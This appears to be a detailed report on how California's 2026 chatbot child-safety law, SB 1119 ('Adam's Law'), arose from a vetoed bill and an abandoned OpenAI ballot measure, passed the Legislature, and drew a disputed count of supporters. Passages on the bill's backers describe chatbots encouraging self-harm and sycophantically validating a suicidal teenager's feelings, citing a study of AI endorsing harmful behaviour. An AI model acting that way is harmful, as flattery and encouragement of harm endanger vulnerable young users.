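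In a joint statement in the same release, Matthew and Maria Raine thanked the three authors and the Legislature, and said that companies had released powerful chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections". They called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". OpenAI, which they were still suing, endorsed the bill that day after negotiations. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents those negotiations as a change in the company's approach to state regulation.

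## Why did California take up chatbots again in 2026, a year after its first law?

In 2025 the Legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom two bills on companion chatbots, and he signed only the milder one, SB 243. He vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, but promised to work with lawmakers on another bill in 2026. Before lawmakers introduced that bill, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure with their own rules for chatbots.

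### The bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 1064 would have stopped operators from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a legislative staff analysis that includes the veto message, lists six:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
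- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement in a way that overrides these safeguards.

Bauer-Kahan had already narrowed the bill in the Senate, dropping several provisions and limiting it to companion chatbots. By late September, nearly 70 organizations were asking Newsom to sign it, more than twice as many as two weeks earlier, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). They included the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and the California Catholic Conference. Attorney General Rob Bonta also backed the bill.

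In the same announcement, Common Sense Media criticized SB 243 without naming it. The group noted that two companion chatbot bills were on the governor's desk and called AB 1064 the only one that "actually protects children". Unlike SB 243, AB 1064 would have kept children from using chatbots that could foreseeably harm them.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that AB 1064 would effectively ban anyone under 18 from general-purpose AI. It gave the example of advice about healthy eating, which most teenagers might find useful but one with an eating disorder could take as encouragement. The chatbot would have no information about the disorder unless the teenager mentioned it. OpenAI's lobbyists also opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

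Newsom largely accepted this argument. He called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He added that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely and judge what it produces, and that the state cannot prepare them by keeping them away from it.

His reading of the bill was plausible. A chatbot writes a new reply to each message, so a developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly prove that they will never occur. If "foreseeably capable" covers any failure a developer could anticipate, the safest way to comply is to exclude children.

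A court could have read the phrase more narrowly, to cover only harm that a reasonable company would expect from its particular product. Staff also described the six behaviors as a closed list of the most egregious ones, but that description fits sexual conversations with children better than excessive validation, which is much harder to define and test for. Companies would have had to decide whether to admit teenagers without knowing which reading a court would choose.

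The governor ended his veto message by committing to "develop a bill next year" that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely.

### Two ballot measures become one

In California, private groups can write a law and put it to the voters if they collect enough signatures. Soon after the veto, Common Sense Media used this process to propose the California Kids AI Safety Act, which went further than AB 1064. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, it would have sorted AI products for children into four risk levels, required safety audits and let minors sue over harm. It would also have banned smartphones in schools.

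OpenAI filed a competing measure on December 5, 2025. Its main terms, as Ballotpedia (2025) describes them, closely followed SB 243: disclosure to minors, a suicide and self-harm protocol, and annual reports to the state. CalMatters (2026) reports that critics called the filing manipulative and saw it as an attempt to block stronger protections. Their suspicion had some basis in the text. Whichever measure received more "yes" votes would have canceled the other, so OpenAI's measure could have defeated the stricter one even if a majority of voters approved both.

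The two organizations avoided that contest by merging their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act on January 9 and said it had written the measure itself. However, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the official text, shows that the proponent submitted it on January 8 as an amendment to initiative 25-0036, which appears to have been OpenAI's. The joint measure dropped the school smartphone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

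OpenAI and Common Sense Media each had something to gain. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections. The announcement included no spending figures for either organization. Two unnamed people said OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The campaign stopped before any vote.

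The measure covered AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, publish a child safety policy and submit to annual independent audits. They would also have had to offer parental controls and, by default, alert a parent with a linked account if a child was at material risk of severe harm, unless the alert was not in the child's best interest.

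Other provisions restricted chatbots that claimed to be human, encouraged children to keep secrets from their parents or promoted isolation from family and friends. The measure barred companies from using children's activity across different services to target them with advertising, and from selling a child's data without a parent's consent. The Attorney General would have enforced the rules. The California Attorney General's official title and summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), puts the likely cost to the state at millions to tens of millions of dollars a year.

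### Why the measure drew opposition

Some groups that had worked with Bauer-Kahan on earlier bills objected to the deal. In February, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California circulated a letter of concern, which Common Cause (2026) published. They addressed it to four legislative committee chairs, including Bauer-Kahan, and asked them to scrutinize the measure.

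They objected mainly to the measure's definition of harm. It required companies to assess only "severe harm", which meant significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A teenager's severe distress would not have counted without such an injury. The measure's rules on isolation and emotional dependence did address some psychological risks, so the critics' objection applied most strongly to the risk assessments and the duty to alert parents.

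According to the letter, the measure would also exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) later complained that it limited families' ability to sue. Common Sense Media's first proposal would have let harmed minors sue, but the official summary of the joint measure mentions only enforcement by the Attorney General. In a letter supporting SB 1119, the advocacy group Children Now also wrote that the initiative had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement.

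The critics also worried that mistakes in the measure would be hard to fix. John Bennett, CITED's director, pointed out in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had approved it. Because chatbots were developing quickly, he wanted the Legislature to be able to respond to new dangers within a year or two.

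Senator Steve Padilla raised a similar objection in January, but he and some news reports described the measure as a constitutional amendment. That did not match the text the backers filed, which amends the Business and Professions Code. The Attorney General's title also calls it an "initiative statute". The difference explains why reports disagree about how many signatures it needed. CalMatters gives 874,641, while LAist gives 546,651, the lower threshold for a statute.

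Bennett's first complaint was that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the other child-safety and consumer groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense Media. Bennett also found the tactics puzzling because the ballot proposal was already a compromise, whereas advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and use it to bargain with the Legislature.

### The halt and the open letter

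On February 10, 2026, the Attorney General issued the initiative's title and summary, which allowed its backers to begin collecting signatures. Two days later, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision "not to go through with" the initiative. In their joint statement (Fairplay, 2026), the groups did not give OpenAI's reasons, but they said a broad coalition had been ready to fight the initiative and would also oppose any OpenAI bill that copied it.

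In a better-known open letter five weeks later, on March 18, child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations called on OpenAI to withdraw the initiative fully. According to EPIC, which signed it, the letter said at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. It also cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million users a week discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. The signatories argued that a company with this record "does not get to write the rules".

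OpenAI halted its campaign before the coalition sent its March letter, so the letter could not have caused the halt, although the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis describes the coalition's criticism first. The coalition's earlier objections may have influenced OpenAI, but so may the cost of a campaign or the prospect of a bill. The coalition probably still wrote in March because OpenAI had paused the effort without formally withdrawing the measure. The committee's staff describe the effort as both "halted" and "on hold".

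### Why both sides preferred the Legislature

By July, supporters and opponents of SB 1119 appeared to agree, according to staff, that the normal legislative process was "far preferable" to a ballot measure. Letters from child-safety groups show that they preferred a bill because it would go through public hearings, they could seek amendments, and a later Legislature could revise the law more easily. They also had an ally in Bauer-Kahan, who chaired one of the committees.

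Staff did not explain the industry's preference, but companies other than OpenAI had reason to share it. Two organizations had written the measure, and lawmakers could hold hearings on it but not change its wording. In the Legislature, trade associations could ask for changes at every stage, so business groups could prefer this process without liking the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the later talks on the bill.

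Common Sense Media had also left this option open from the start, promising in its January announcement to use "every path available", including quick action in the Legislature. Bauer-Kahan welcomed the partnership that day but told KQED that the Legislature's role "remains unchanged". Padilla, too, said lawmakers and the governor should deal with the issue through a public process.

### How the twin bills grew out of the measure

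Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, five days after Encode AI and Fairplay announced OpenAI's retreat. Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried the twin bill, AB 2023. Between them, the three legislators had written the chatbot law Newsom signed, the bill he vetoed and the law that created the age signal. On March 26, eight days after the open letter, Steyer endorsed their proposal in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) and promised to help pass it.

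Staff wrote that the twin bills sought to build on the initiative's framework, and the texts support this. Both the initiative and the June version of SB 1119 required companies to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use, and academic research and regulatory guidance. Their crisis protocols had the same three parts: help within the service, notice to a linked parent, and a warning to the child that a parent might be told.

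But the legislators changed many of the terms that critics had attacked:

| | Joint ballot measure | SB 1119 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | All four covered harms, including severe psychological harm |
| Notice to a linked parent | "In a timely manner" | Within 12 hours |
| Age below which parents can block access | 13 | 16 |
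| Sale of a child's data | Allowed with a parent's consent | Banned unless the bill expressly authorized it |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Public prosecutors, and lawsuits by children who suffered actual harm |

The bill also added default limits on memory and time. But the initiative would have let parents decide whether a company could train its AI on their child's data, and the staff's list of parental controls in SB 1119 does not include that choice.

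Encode had threatened to fight any OpenAI legislation that mirrored the initiative. By July it supported SB 1119, though it still wanted a stronger bill. This suggests that it had objected more to the initiative's weaker terms and OpenAI's control over them than to the basic design.

The twin bills also had to overcome the main objection that had led Newsom to veto AB 1064. Adam's Law targets many of the behaviors that Bauer-Kahan had wanted to prohibit with that bill. Its "reasonable measures" standard met Newsom's objection by letting a company offer a chatbot to teenagers without having to show that it is incapable of a harmful reply.

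### Why it happened in 2026

The veto best explains the timing. It blocked a bill that both houses had passed, but left Bauer-Kahan and Common Sense Media with the governor's public promise to try again the following year. Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, so the 2026 session was his last chance to keep that promise. It gave lawmakers good reason to think he would sign a bill that avoided a ban, though it did not guarantee that one would pass.

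Lawmakers would probably have returned to chatbots even without the ballot campaign. Senator Padilla wrote California's first chatbot law, SB 243, and his office had separately announced plans to strengthen it through another bill, SB 300. The new bill would add stricter age checks and tighter limits on sexual content. Padilla's office cited OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would engage in sexually explicit conversations.

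The threat of a ballot measure may have added urgency in January, since it could have created rules that lawmakers could not easily amend. They had seen gig economy companies spend $200 million in 2020 on a successful measure that largely exempted those companies from a state employment law. But OpenAI had stepped back from the ballot effort before Padilla introduced SB 1119. The June 25 deadline to qualify measures for the November ballot then passed more than two months before the final votes, so the threat cannot explain why the bill kept moving through the summer.

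The campaign probably had a larger effect on the bill's contents and on OpenAI's position. The company's lobbyists opposed AB 1064 in 2025. By January 2026, OpenAI had publicly endorsed age checks, risk assessments and independent audits for its own product, and it would have struggled to argue a few months later that they were unworkable.

Public attention to deaths gave lawmakers a reason to act, but growing pressure after the 2025 session better explains the timing. The Raines had already sued when the Legislature passed both 2025 bills, and Newsom vetoed AB 1064 even though its supporters had cited Adam's death. On December 9, 2025, a group of 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that encouraged suicide, drug use and secrecy from parents. They called for independent audits and regular assessments of the effects on children, and Assembly staff later used their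 list of requests to show what SB 1119 would put into law.

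## How did the bill get through the Legislature?

SB 1119 passed easily, in six and a half months. No senator ever voted against it, and it never drew more than four no votes in the Assembly, which came on the last day. The dates and earlier votes below come from LegiScan. The Assembly's final tally comes from the press release by Senator Steve Padilla and his coauthors, and the Senate's comes from the *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) for August 31.

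| Date in 2026 | Step | For and against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | Introduced in the Senate | | |
| March 25 | Full text added | | |
| April 20 | Senate privacy committee | 7–0 | 2 |
| April 21 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 | 0 |
| April 28 | Amended | | |
| May 11 | Placed on the Senate's suspense file | 7–0 | 0 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0 | 1 |
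| May 19 | Senate floor | 39–0 | 1 |
| June 16 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 10–1 | 1 |
| June 25 | Amended | | |
| July 1 | Assembly privacy committee | 12–2 | 1 |
| August 5 | Placed on the Assembly's suspense file | | |
| August 13 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 | 3 |
| August 17 | Amended on the Assembly floor | | |
| August 28 | Amended for the last time | | |
| August 31 | Assembly floor | 64–4 | 12 |
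| August 31 | Concurrence in the Senate | 39–0 | 1 |

The last column matters because an ordinary California bill needs a majority of all the seats in a house, 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. Not voting therefore hurts a bill as much as voting no, and members sometimes abstain to show doubt without openly opposing it. For example, in the August 31 transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2026), David Tangipa, a Republican, asked colleagues to abstain on a child care budget bill because of its long-term cost. The bill passed 55 to 0.

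### A late text and two hearings in two days

Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February but did not add its full text until March 25. This caused little delay, because the Legislature's rules barred action on the bill before March 20. On April 8, the Senate Rules Committee sent it to the privacy and judiciary committees, which heard it on April 20 and 21. The hearings were probably so close together because bills that cost the state money have to leave their policy committees by a spring deadline.

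Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote their analysis before the privacy committee had met, and described the bill as they expected it to read afterward. They could do this because Padilla had already agreed to minor amendments for the privacy committee. He had also agreed to clarify an advertising provision for the Judiciary Committee, so most of the bargaining with both committees took place before the public hearings.

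According to the Senate's floor analysis, all seven yes votes in the privacy committee came from Democrats, including Padilla. The committee's two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote. The next day, two other Republicans, Roger Niello and Suzette Valladares, voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee. When the Appropriations Committee approved it on May 14, Republican Megan Dahle voted yes and Seyarto again did not vote.

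No senator voted against the bill on the floor on May 19, and only one missed the vote, so at least one of Jones and Seyarto must have supported it by then.

The Senate's unanimity is more surprising given that floor staff listed five organizations in support of the bill and ten opposed on May 14. Most of the opponents were business groups, but the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective also opposed it, and by July both were offering support if lawmakers made the bill stronger. Senators could also vote yes in May without committing to the final text, since they would vote again on any changes the Assembly made.

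The Assembly passed the twin bill, AB 2023, a week later. FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2026) shows 66 votes in favor, including those of Republicans Josh Hoover, Phillip Chen and Kate Sanchez. By the end of May, each house had approved its own version of the law by a wide margin, though lawmakers could still disagree about the wording.

### What staff expected it to cost

The Senate Appropriations Committee expected "significant" and "major" costs for the Attorney General but gave no dollar estimate. Its staff also warned that new lawsuits could put similar pressure on the courts' budget.

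Staff could not be more precise because they did not know how many operators there were in California. The closest figure they gave was an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide. They also mentioned that the governor had proposed $70 million in general support for the trial courts, though none of it was set aside for SB 1119.

These estimates applied to the April 28 text, which required yearly audits of operators. The enacted law requires fewer audits and limits the duties that families can sue over. The costs to the Attorney General and the courts may therefore be lower than staff expected in May, though they are still hard to predict.

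The committee put the bill on its suspense file on May 11 and released it three days later without asking for changes.

### Three friendly chairs in the Assembly

In the Assembly, the bill had to pass three committees, each chaired by one of its authors or coauthors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the privacy committee, Buffy Wicks chairs Appropriations, and Ash Kalra, a coauthor, chairs Judiciary. The list of coauthors changed on June 16 and July 2, so some may have joined only after the hearings began. Sanchez was the only Republican among the nine authors and coauthors.

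A chair has a lot of influence over when a committee hears a bill and what its staff recommend, but still needs the other members' votes. SB 1119 met its first no vote in Kalra's committee on June 16, when it passed 10 to 1. Bauer-Kahan's committee approved it 12 to 2 on July 1, much the same result as the 13 to 2 it had given AB 2023, according to the Assembly privacy committee. (LegiScan also has an entry saying that the committee postponed its July 1 hearing, but the vote carries the same date.)

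The Assembly originally planned for its privacy committee to hear the bill first, but it reversed the order on June 4. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, chaired by Kalra, therefore considered the April text and never voted on the amendments Padilla made on June 25. The amended version went to the privacy committee, the last policy committee to review the bill. Its chair, Bauer-Kahan, had helped write the twin bill.

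The bill faced a greater risk on August 13, when Wicks's committee decided which bills in its suspense file would advance. The California Senate's summary for that date shows how many the committee held back, including SB 833, on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, and one of Padilla's own bills, SB 10, on climate plans. The committee released SB 1119 by 11 votes to 1, with three members not voting, and did not require amendments. Having Wicks as chair must have helped, but with 11 votes in favor, the bill did not depend on her alone.

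### Amendments up to the last possible day

SB 1119 could have gone to a floor vote soon after August 13, but the Assembly amended it on August 17 and again on Friday, August 28, three days before the session's final deadline. Wicks later said that the authors had "negotiated for months with stakeholders", and the dates suggest that some of those talks continued into the last week.

The second set of amendments came so late that the Assembly first had to suspend Joint Rule 61(b)(16), which sets the deadline for amending bills on the floor. The California Constitution has a stricter requirement that a bill's final text be public for 72 hours before either house votes to pass it, except in an emergency declared by the governor. Text published on Friday could get a vote on Monday, August 31, but another change over the weekend would have pushed the vote past the deadline for passing bills.

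SB 1119 had to pass on Monday because it had no urgency clause. In an even-numbered year, the Legislature generally cannot pass bills after August 31 unless they are urgency measures, which take effect at once and need a two-thirds vote. On September 1, the Assembly was able to approve a bill creating Dolly Parton Day because that bill had an urgency clause.

Lawmakers therefore voted on text that was three days old. They had known the bill's basic design since the spring, but no committee held a hearing on the August 17 or August 28 version. Anyone who objected to the new wording had only a weekend to study it and persuade legislators to vote no.

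### The votes on August 31

The Assembly had dozens of bills left to consider when it met that Monday morning. Josh Lowenthal, the speaker pro tempore and another of SB 1119's coauthors, presided for much of the day. CalMatters' transcript shows that members passed many uncontested bills within a minute or two of the author's short introduction. They broke for dinner and were told to return at 6:45 because they had "a midnight deadline".

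SB 1119 passed the Assembly 64 to 4. Democrats held 60 of the 80 seats, so at least four Republicans must have voted for it. The authors' press release does not list the four opponents.

The reasons 12 members did not vote are less clear. According to the transcript, 77 members had voted for a budget bill that afternoon, so at least nine of the 12 were in the chamber that day but did not vote on SB 1119. Some may have had reservations, and others may have been away from their desks.

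Even so, 64 votes was a strong result for a technology bill. Earlier that day, the Assembly had given final approval to AB 1609, which requires many businesses to let customers reach a human and to disclose when a chatbot is answering them. It passed 41 to 16, with the minimum number of votes it needed. Another contested bill, SB 1203, would require more training for security guards. Hoover and two other Republicans spoke against it, mostly because of its cost to employers and public agencies, and it passed 45 to 17.

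SB 1119 then went back to the Senate, where members gave unanimous consent to take it up at once, without waiting for it to appear on the daily agenda. Any senator could have blocked this by objecting. In the Assembly that day, Hoover had objected to a similar request from Democrats on a group of budget bills and forced a vote on the request.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 39 votes to 0, the same result as its vote in May, according to the California Senate's summary. Senators approved another Padilla bill, on AI and mental health professionals, by 40 to 0 on the same day, so all 40 seats were filled and one senator did not vote on SB 1119.

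Senators were more divided on two other AI bills that day. They approved one on automated decisions in employment by 28 to 10, and another on notice to workers displaced by technology by 29 to 10. Republicans held ten seats, so at least nine of them must have voted for SB 1119. Many were evidently willing to regulate what a chatbot may do with children, but not to back new rules for employers.

### Why AB 2023 stopped and SB 1119 went on

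AB 2023, the companion bill to SB 1119, advanced at about the same pace for most of the year. On June 15, the Senate's privacy committee approved it 7 to 1 and sent it to the Judiciary Committee. By late August it was waiting for a vote on the Senate floor, but Padilla had it moved to the inactive file on August 30, the day before SB 1119 passed. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for August 31 and September 1 lists no further action on it. Because the two-year session was ending, AB 2023 could not carry over into 2027.

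Only one of the twin bills had to pass, but the lawmakers who wrote them did not explain in their press release why they chose SB 1119. Neither bill had a shorter route, since both still needed a floor vote in the second house and then concurrence in the first. AB 2023 had drawn a no vote in the Senate and SB 1119 had not, but one vote is unlikely to have worried the lawmakers when the bill had so much support.

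The timing is better evidence. Padilla set AB 2023 aside two days after the Assembly made its last amendments to SB 1119. By then the 72-hour waiting period for SB 1119 was under way, and switching to AB 2023 would have required that bill to contain the same final text. The authors had probably settled on SB 1119 by August 28 and kept AB 2023 available until they were confident they would not need it.

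### Padilla's other chatbot bills

In January, Padilla had rewritten SB 300, originally a bill about conflicts of interest, to strengthen SB 243. Wicks's committee passed it 13 to 0. It went to the inactive file on August 30 at the request of Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). This was probably because SB 1119 was about to delete the provisions SB 300 would have strengthened.

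SB 867, the toy bill, did reach the governor, after the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 39 to 0.

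## Who were the roughly 250 organizations behind the bill?

Nobody appears to have published a list of 250 organizations that supported Adam's Law, and it is unclear who first counted them, when, or how. The official record has far fewer names. In June and July 2026, twelve organizations registered full support with the two Assembly policy committees, and six more offered support if lawmakers amended the bill. Even if all 18 belong to the 250, more than 230 remain unidentified.

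### A figure without a source

Senator Steve Padilla and his coauthors did not cite the figure of roughly 250 organizations when the bill passed, though they had good reason to publicize it. In their August 31 press release, they celebrated an "overwhelming show of bipartisan support" and gave the vote totals in both houses. They credited families, children's advocates and safety experts, but did not name or count any organizations. The only supporters they quoted, apart from themselves, were Adam Raine's parents.

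In his September 10 remarks, as they appear in MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom does not mention the groups behind any of the 13 bills he signed either. He talks about protecting children from unregulated technology in general. Lecher reported the same day that the chatbot law had broader support than a new law on "addictive" social media, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked Newsom to veto. Lecher's example was OpenAI's backing of the chatbot law.

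The figure may still be accurate. An organizer could have announced it at a press conference or in a letter to the governor. But without a list of the organizations, readers can't tell whether 250 of them endorsed the final text, an earlier draft or a wider campaign for children's safety online.

### What the Legislature recorded

Staff of the Senate privacy committee listed five supporters for the April 20 hearing and named only one of them, Encode, in their opening summary. The Senate floor analysis in May also listed five. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for June 16 listed ten, as did the Assembly privacy committee's analysis for July 1.

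Eight names appear on both the June and July lists of ten. Bright Light Strategies and the California Catholic Conference are only on the June list, while Children Now and the Alameda County Office of Education are only on the July list. The Catholic Conference still supported the bill in July, though that month's list doesn't include it. Each list therefore leaves out some supporters, but few omissions are known.

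Combining the two lists gives the fullest picture of the bill's registered backers in early summer:

| Type of organization | Full support | Support if amended |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety and parent groups | Children Now; Common Sense Media; Mothers Against Media Addiction | Children's Advocacy Institute; Parent Collective |
| Technology-policy groups | California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED); Center for AI and Digital Policy; Encode; Project Liberty; Transparency Coalition.AI | Oakland Privacy |
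| Education | Alameda County Office of Education; Los Angeles Unified School District | CFT, a teachers' union |
| Religious groups | California Catholic Conference | |
| Others | Bright Light Strategies | Consumer Attorneys of California; Meridian Governance |

No policy committee heard the bill after July 1, so organizations that decided to support it later in the summer had fewer chances to register. Senate floor staff also list positions, as they did in May, and any later names are most likely to appear in their analysis for the final vote on August 31. The registered total may well have grown by then, but an increase from ten to 250 in two months would have been extraordinary unless many groups signed a single letter.

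### What could account for the gap

Counts of a bill's supporters can differ widely, as they did in 2025 for AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, from the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, reported that more than two dozen organizations had written a joint letter to senators. By September 22, Common Sense Media counted nearly 70 supporting organizations. Three weeks later, after the veto, Contra Costa News' *Governor signs social media warning label and nudification legislation* (2025) reported "over 20".

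The two figures, "over 20" and 70, were published within a month of each other. "Over 20" is literally true of 70, but few people who knew the higher number would put it that way. The lower figure may have come from an older list or from a count of formally registered positions.

A similar difference in counting probably explains most of the gap for SB 1119, although this is an inference. The figure of 250 most likely came from a sign-on letter, which an organization can join in a few minutes. Writing its own letter to a committee takes more work and usually requires someone to read the bill. A sign-on letter to Newsom would not have appeared in any committee's list, but its organizers would have had to work fast, because he signed SB 1119 ten days after it passed. Supporters of AB 1064 had about a month to lobby him.

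The letter, if there was one, may also have covered more than Adam's Law. At a September 26, 2025 press conference announced by Common Sense Media (2025), speakers urged Newsom to sign both AB 1064 and AB 56, a bill requiring warning labels on addictive social media platforms. In 2026 he had even more children's safety bills to consider. A coalition that endorsed several of them together could have included organizations that cared mostly about social media and had never studied the chatbot bill.

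The twin bill, AB 2023, could account for a few more names. Staff keep a separate list for each bill, so a group that wrote only about AB 2023 might not appear in the SB 1119 analyses. CITED avoided this problem by writing about both bills in one letter.

The total also depends on what counts as one organization. CITED is a project of California Common Cause, so one organizer might list both and another might count them as one. A national association could sign together with its state and local chapters. Listing related groups separately wouldn't be dishonest, but it could make the list much longer than the number of independent decisions to support the bill.

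The March open letter to OpenAI is a poor guide to who supported SB 1119. It opposed the company's ballot measure, and signing it did not commit anyone to the bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, for example, signed the letter but is on neither Assembly list.

### Why the known supporters wanted the law

The best-known child-safety groups had already abandoned one chatbot bill they considered too weak. According to Tech Policy Press' *What tech bills California Governor Newsom signed or vetoed in 2025*, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' organization, withdrew their support for SB 243 after lawmakers weakened it, and they backed AB 1064 instead. Their registered support for SB 1119 is therefore better evidence that they approved of its contents than a signature on a long letter would be. But they registered before the August amendments, and their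 support for the June text does not prove that they approved of the final one.

Children Now, a statewide advocacy group, and Encode, a youth-founded AI policy group, supported the bill while urging lawmakers to strengthen it.

CITED made the most detailed case among the supporters whose letters Assembly privacy staff quoted. It was particularly worried about sycophancy, which it called "a curated design choice". Its example was a teenager who tells a chatbot that they feel worthless and want to disappear. CITED argued that a sycophantic model is rewarded with positive feedback for validating that feeling, when it should direct the teenager to crisis services.

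Committee staff agreed that sycophancy could be dangerous but said developers can create it inadvertently. They cited a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than people's answers did. Users trusted the sycophantic systems more and wanted to keep using them. A company might therefore create sycophancy by accident and then have a commercial reason not to fix it. This makes CITED's accusation more plausible but doesn't prove that anyone intended the harm.

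CITED's statistics are harder to assess because it attributed them only to unspecified reports from the previous year. It wrote that more than half of students had used chatbots for homework and that 20% had had a romantic relationship with AI. The 20% figure is high enough that a reader would want to know which students the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

CITED's other main concern was privacy. Children who become attached to a chatbot may tell it things they would tell nobody else, and companies could use those conversations to train their models or sell advertising. CITED particularly liked the bill's protective default settings, because parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". This is a strong argument, even for parents who know a lot about technology.

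The California Catholic Conference, which represents the state's Catholic bishops on public policy, was partly concerned about children becoming attached to chatbots at all, while CITED wanted to change what companies gain from that attachment. In a letter that Assembly Judiciary staff quoted, the conference welcomed the requirement that operators look for risks before harm occurs, calling this a prudent approach to innovation. It also supported telling children when they are talking to AI, since such systems "cannot replace authentic human relationships, guidance, and care".

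Less is known about why the schools joined. Privacy committee staff reported in one sentence that Los Angeles Unified and several other supporters said the bill would enact important protections for children. The district and the Alameda County Office of Education may also have had a direct stake in the rules, because the law could apply to a companion chatbot that a school offers its pupils. The exemption for colleges does not extend to schools.

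Several prominent backers of AB 1064, the 2025 bill, are missing from both Assembly lists for SB 1119. They include the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch, the advocacy group Tech Oversight and the California Department of Justice. They were likely candidates to join over the summer, but their support for AB 1064 does not establish that they did.

### Who organized the campaign

Unlike AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, SB 1119 had no outside sponsor. A sponsor normally helps find witnesses, collect letters and answer legislators' questions. The authors' offices probably did much of this work, with help from groups such as Common Sense Media.

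Assembly privacy staff named the California Chamber of Commerce as the leader of a business coalition opposing the bill, but they named no leader for the supporters. They described the supporters as a broad coalition, which may mean only that similar groups wanted the same result.

The supporters' known activities were fairly conventional. They wrote to committees, and Maria Raine testified and joined the bill's authors at their April press conference. The authors said they had worked "side by side with families and children's advocates" throughout the process, but did not say which advocates attended meetings or what they asked for. Their August press release does not mention an advertising campaign, a poll or a budget.

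The campaign for AB 1064 was more visible, at least in its last weeks. At the September press conference, parents and young people joined Steyer and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in asking Newsom to sign. Almost two dozen friends of a Marin County teenager who had died by suicide also supported the bereaved parents' appeal in October, Common Sense Media reported. A count of organizations would leave out these individuals.

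Common Sense Media also announced in 2025 that, in polling, Americans of both parties supported AI safeguards by a margin of 9 to 1. That result concerned safeguards in general. It does not measure support for AB 1064, let alone SB 1119, which lawmakers introduced the following year. People who want some regulation may disagree about a two-hour daily limit or a family's right to sue.

Supporters of SB 1119 had less need to aim a public campaign at the governor, because Newsom had already promised to work on a new bill and OpenAI endorsed this one.

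Spending on the campaign is difficult to isolate. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent in total, but not how much they spent on each bill. Joining a sign-on letter costs almost nothing, so the number of signers is a poor guide to spending.

### What a long list says about influence

The Senate's first vote on the bill, in May, was unanimous, although its floor staff listed only five supporters at the time. This is the clearest evidence that the bill did not depend on 250 endorsements. Any large coalition that formed afterward could have helped keep senators' support, but it could not have caused that vote.

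Newsom vetoed AB 1064 despite its long list of backers. He objected that it might shut teenagers out of chatbots, and more endorsements would not have answered that concern.

A varied coalition can still matter to legislators, because a member can vote for a bill backed by Catholic bishops, a large school district and technology-policy groups without appearing to side with one interest. The ten or twelve organizations on the official lists already provided that variety, so another 200 would have added less if most of them were similar child-safety groups.

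A simple count also gives every organization the same weight. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, is one entry, and so is Bright Light Strategies. Maria Raine gave important testimony, but she would be counted only if she represented an organization.

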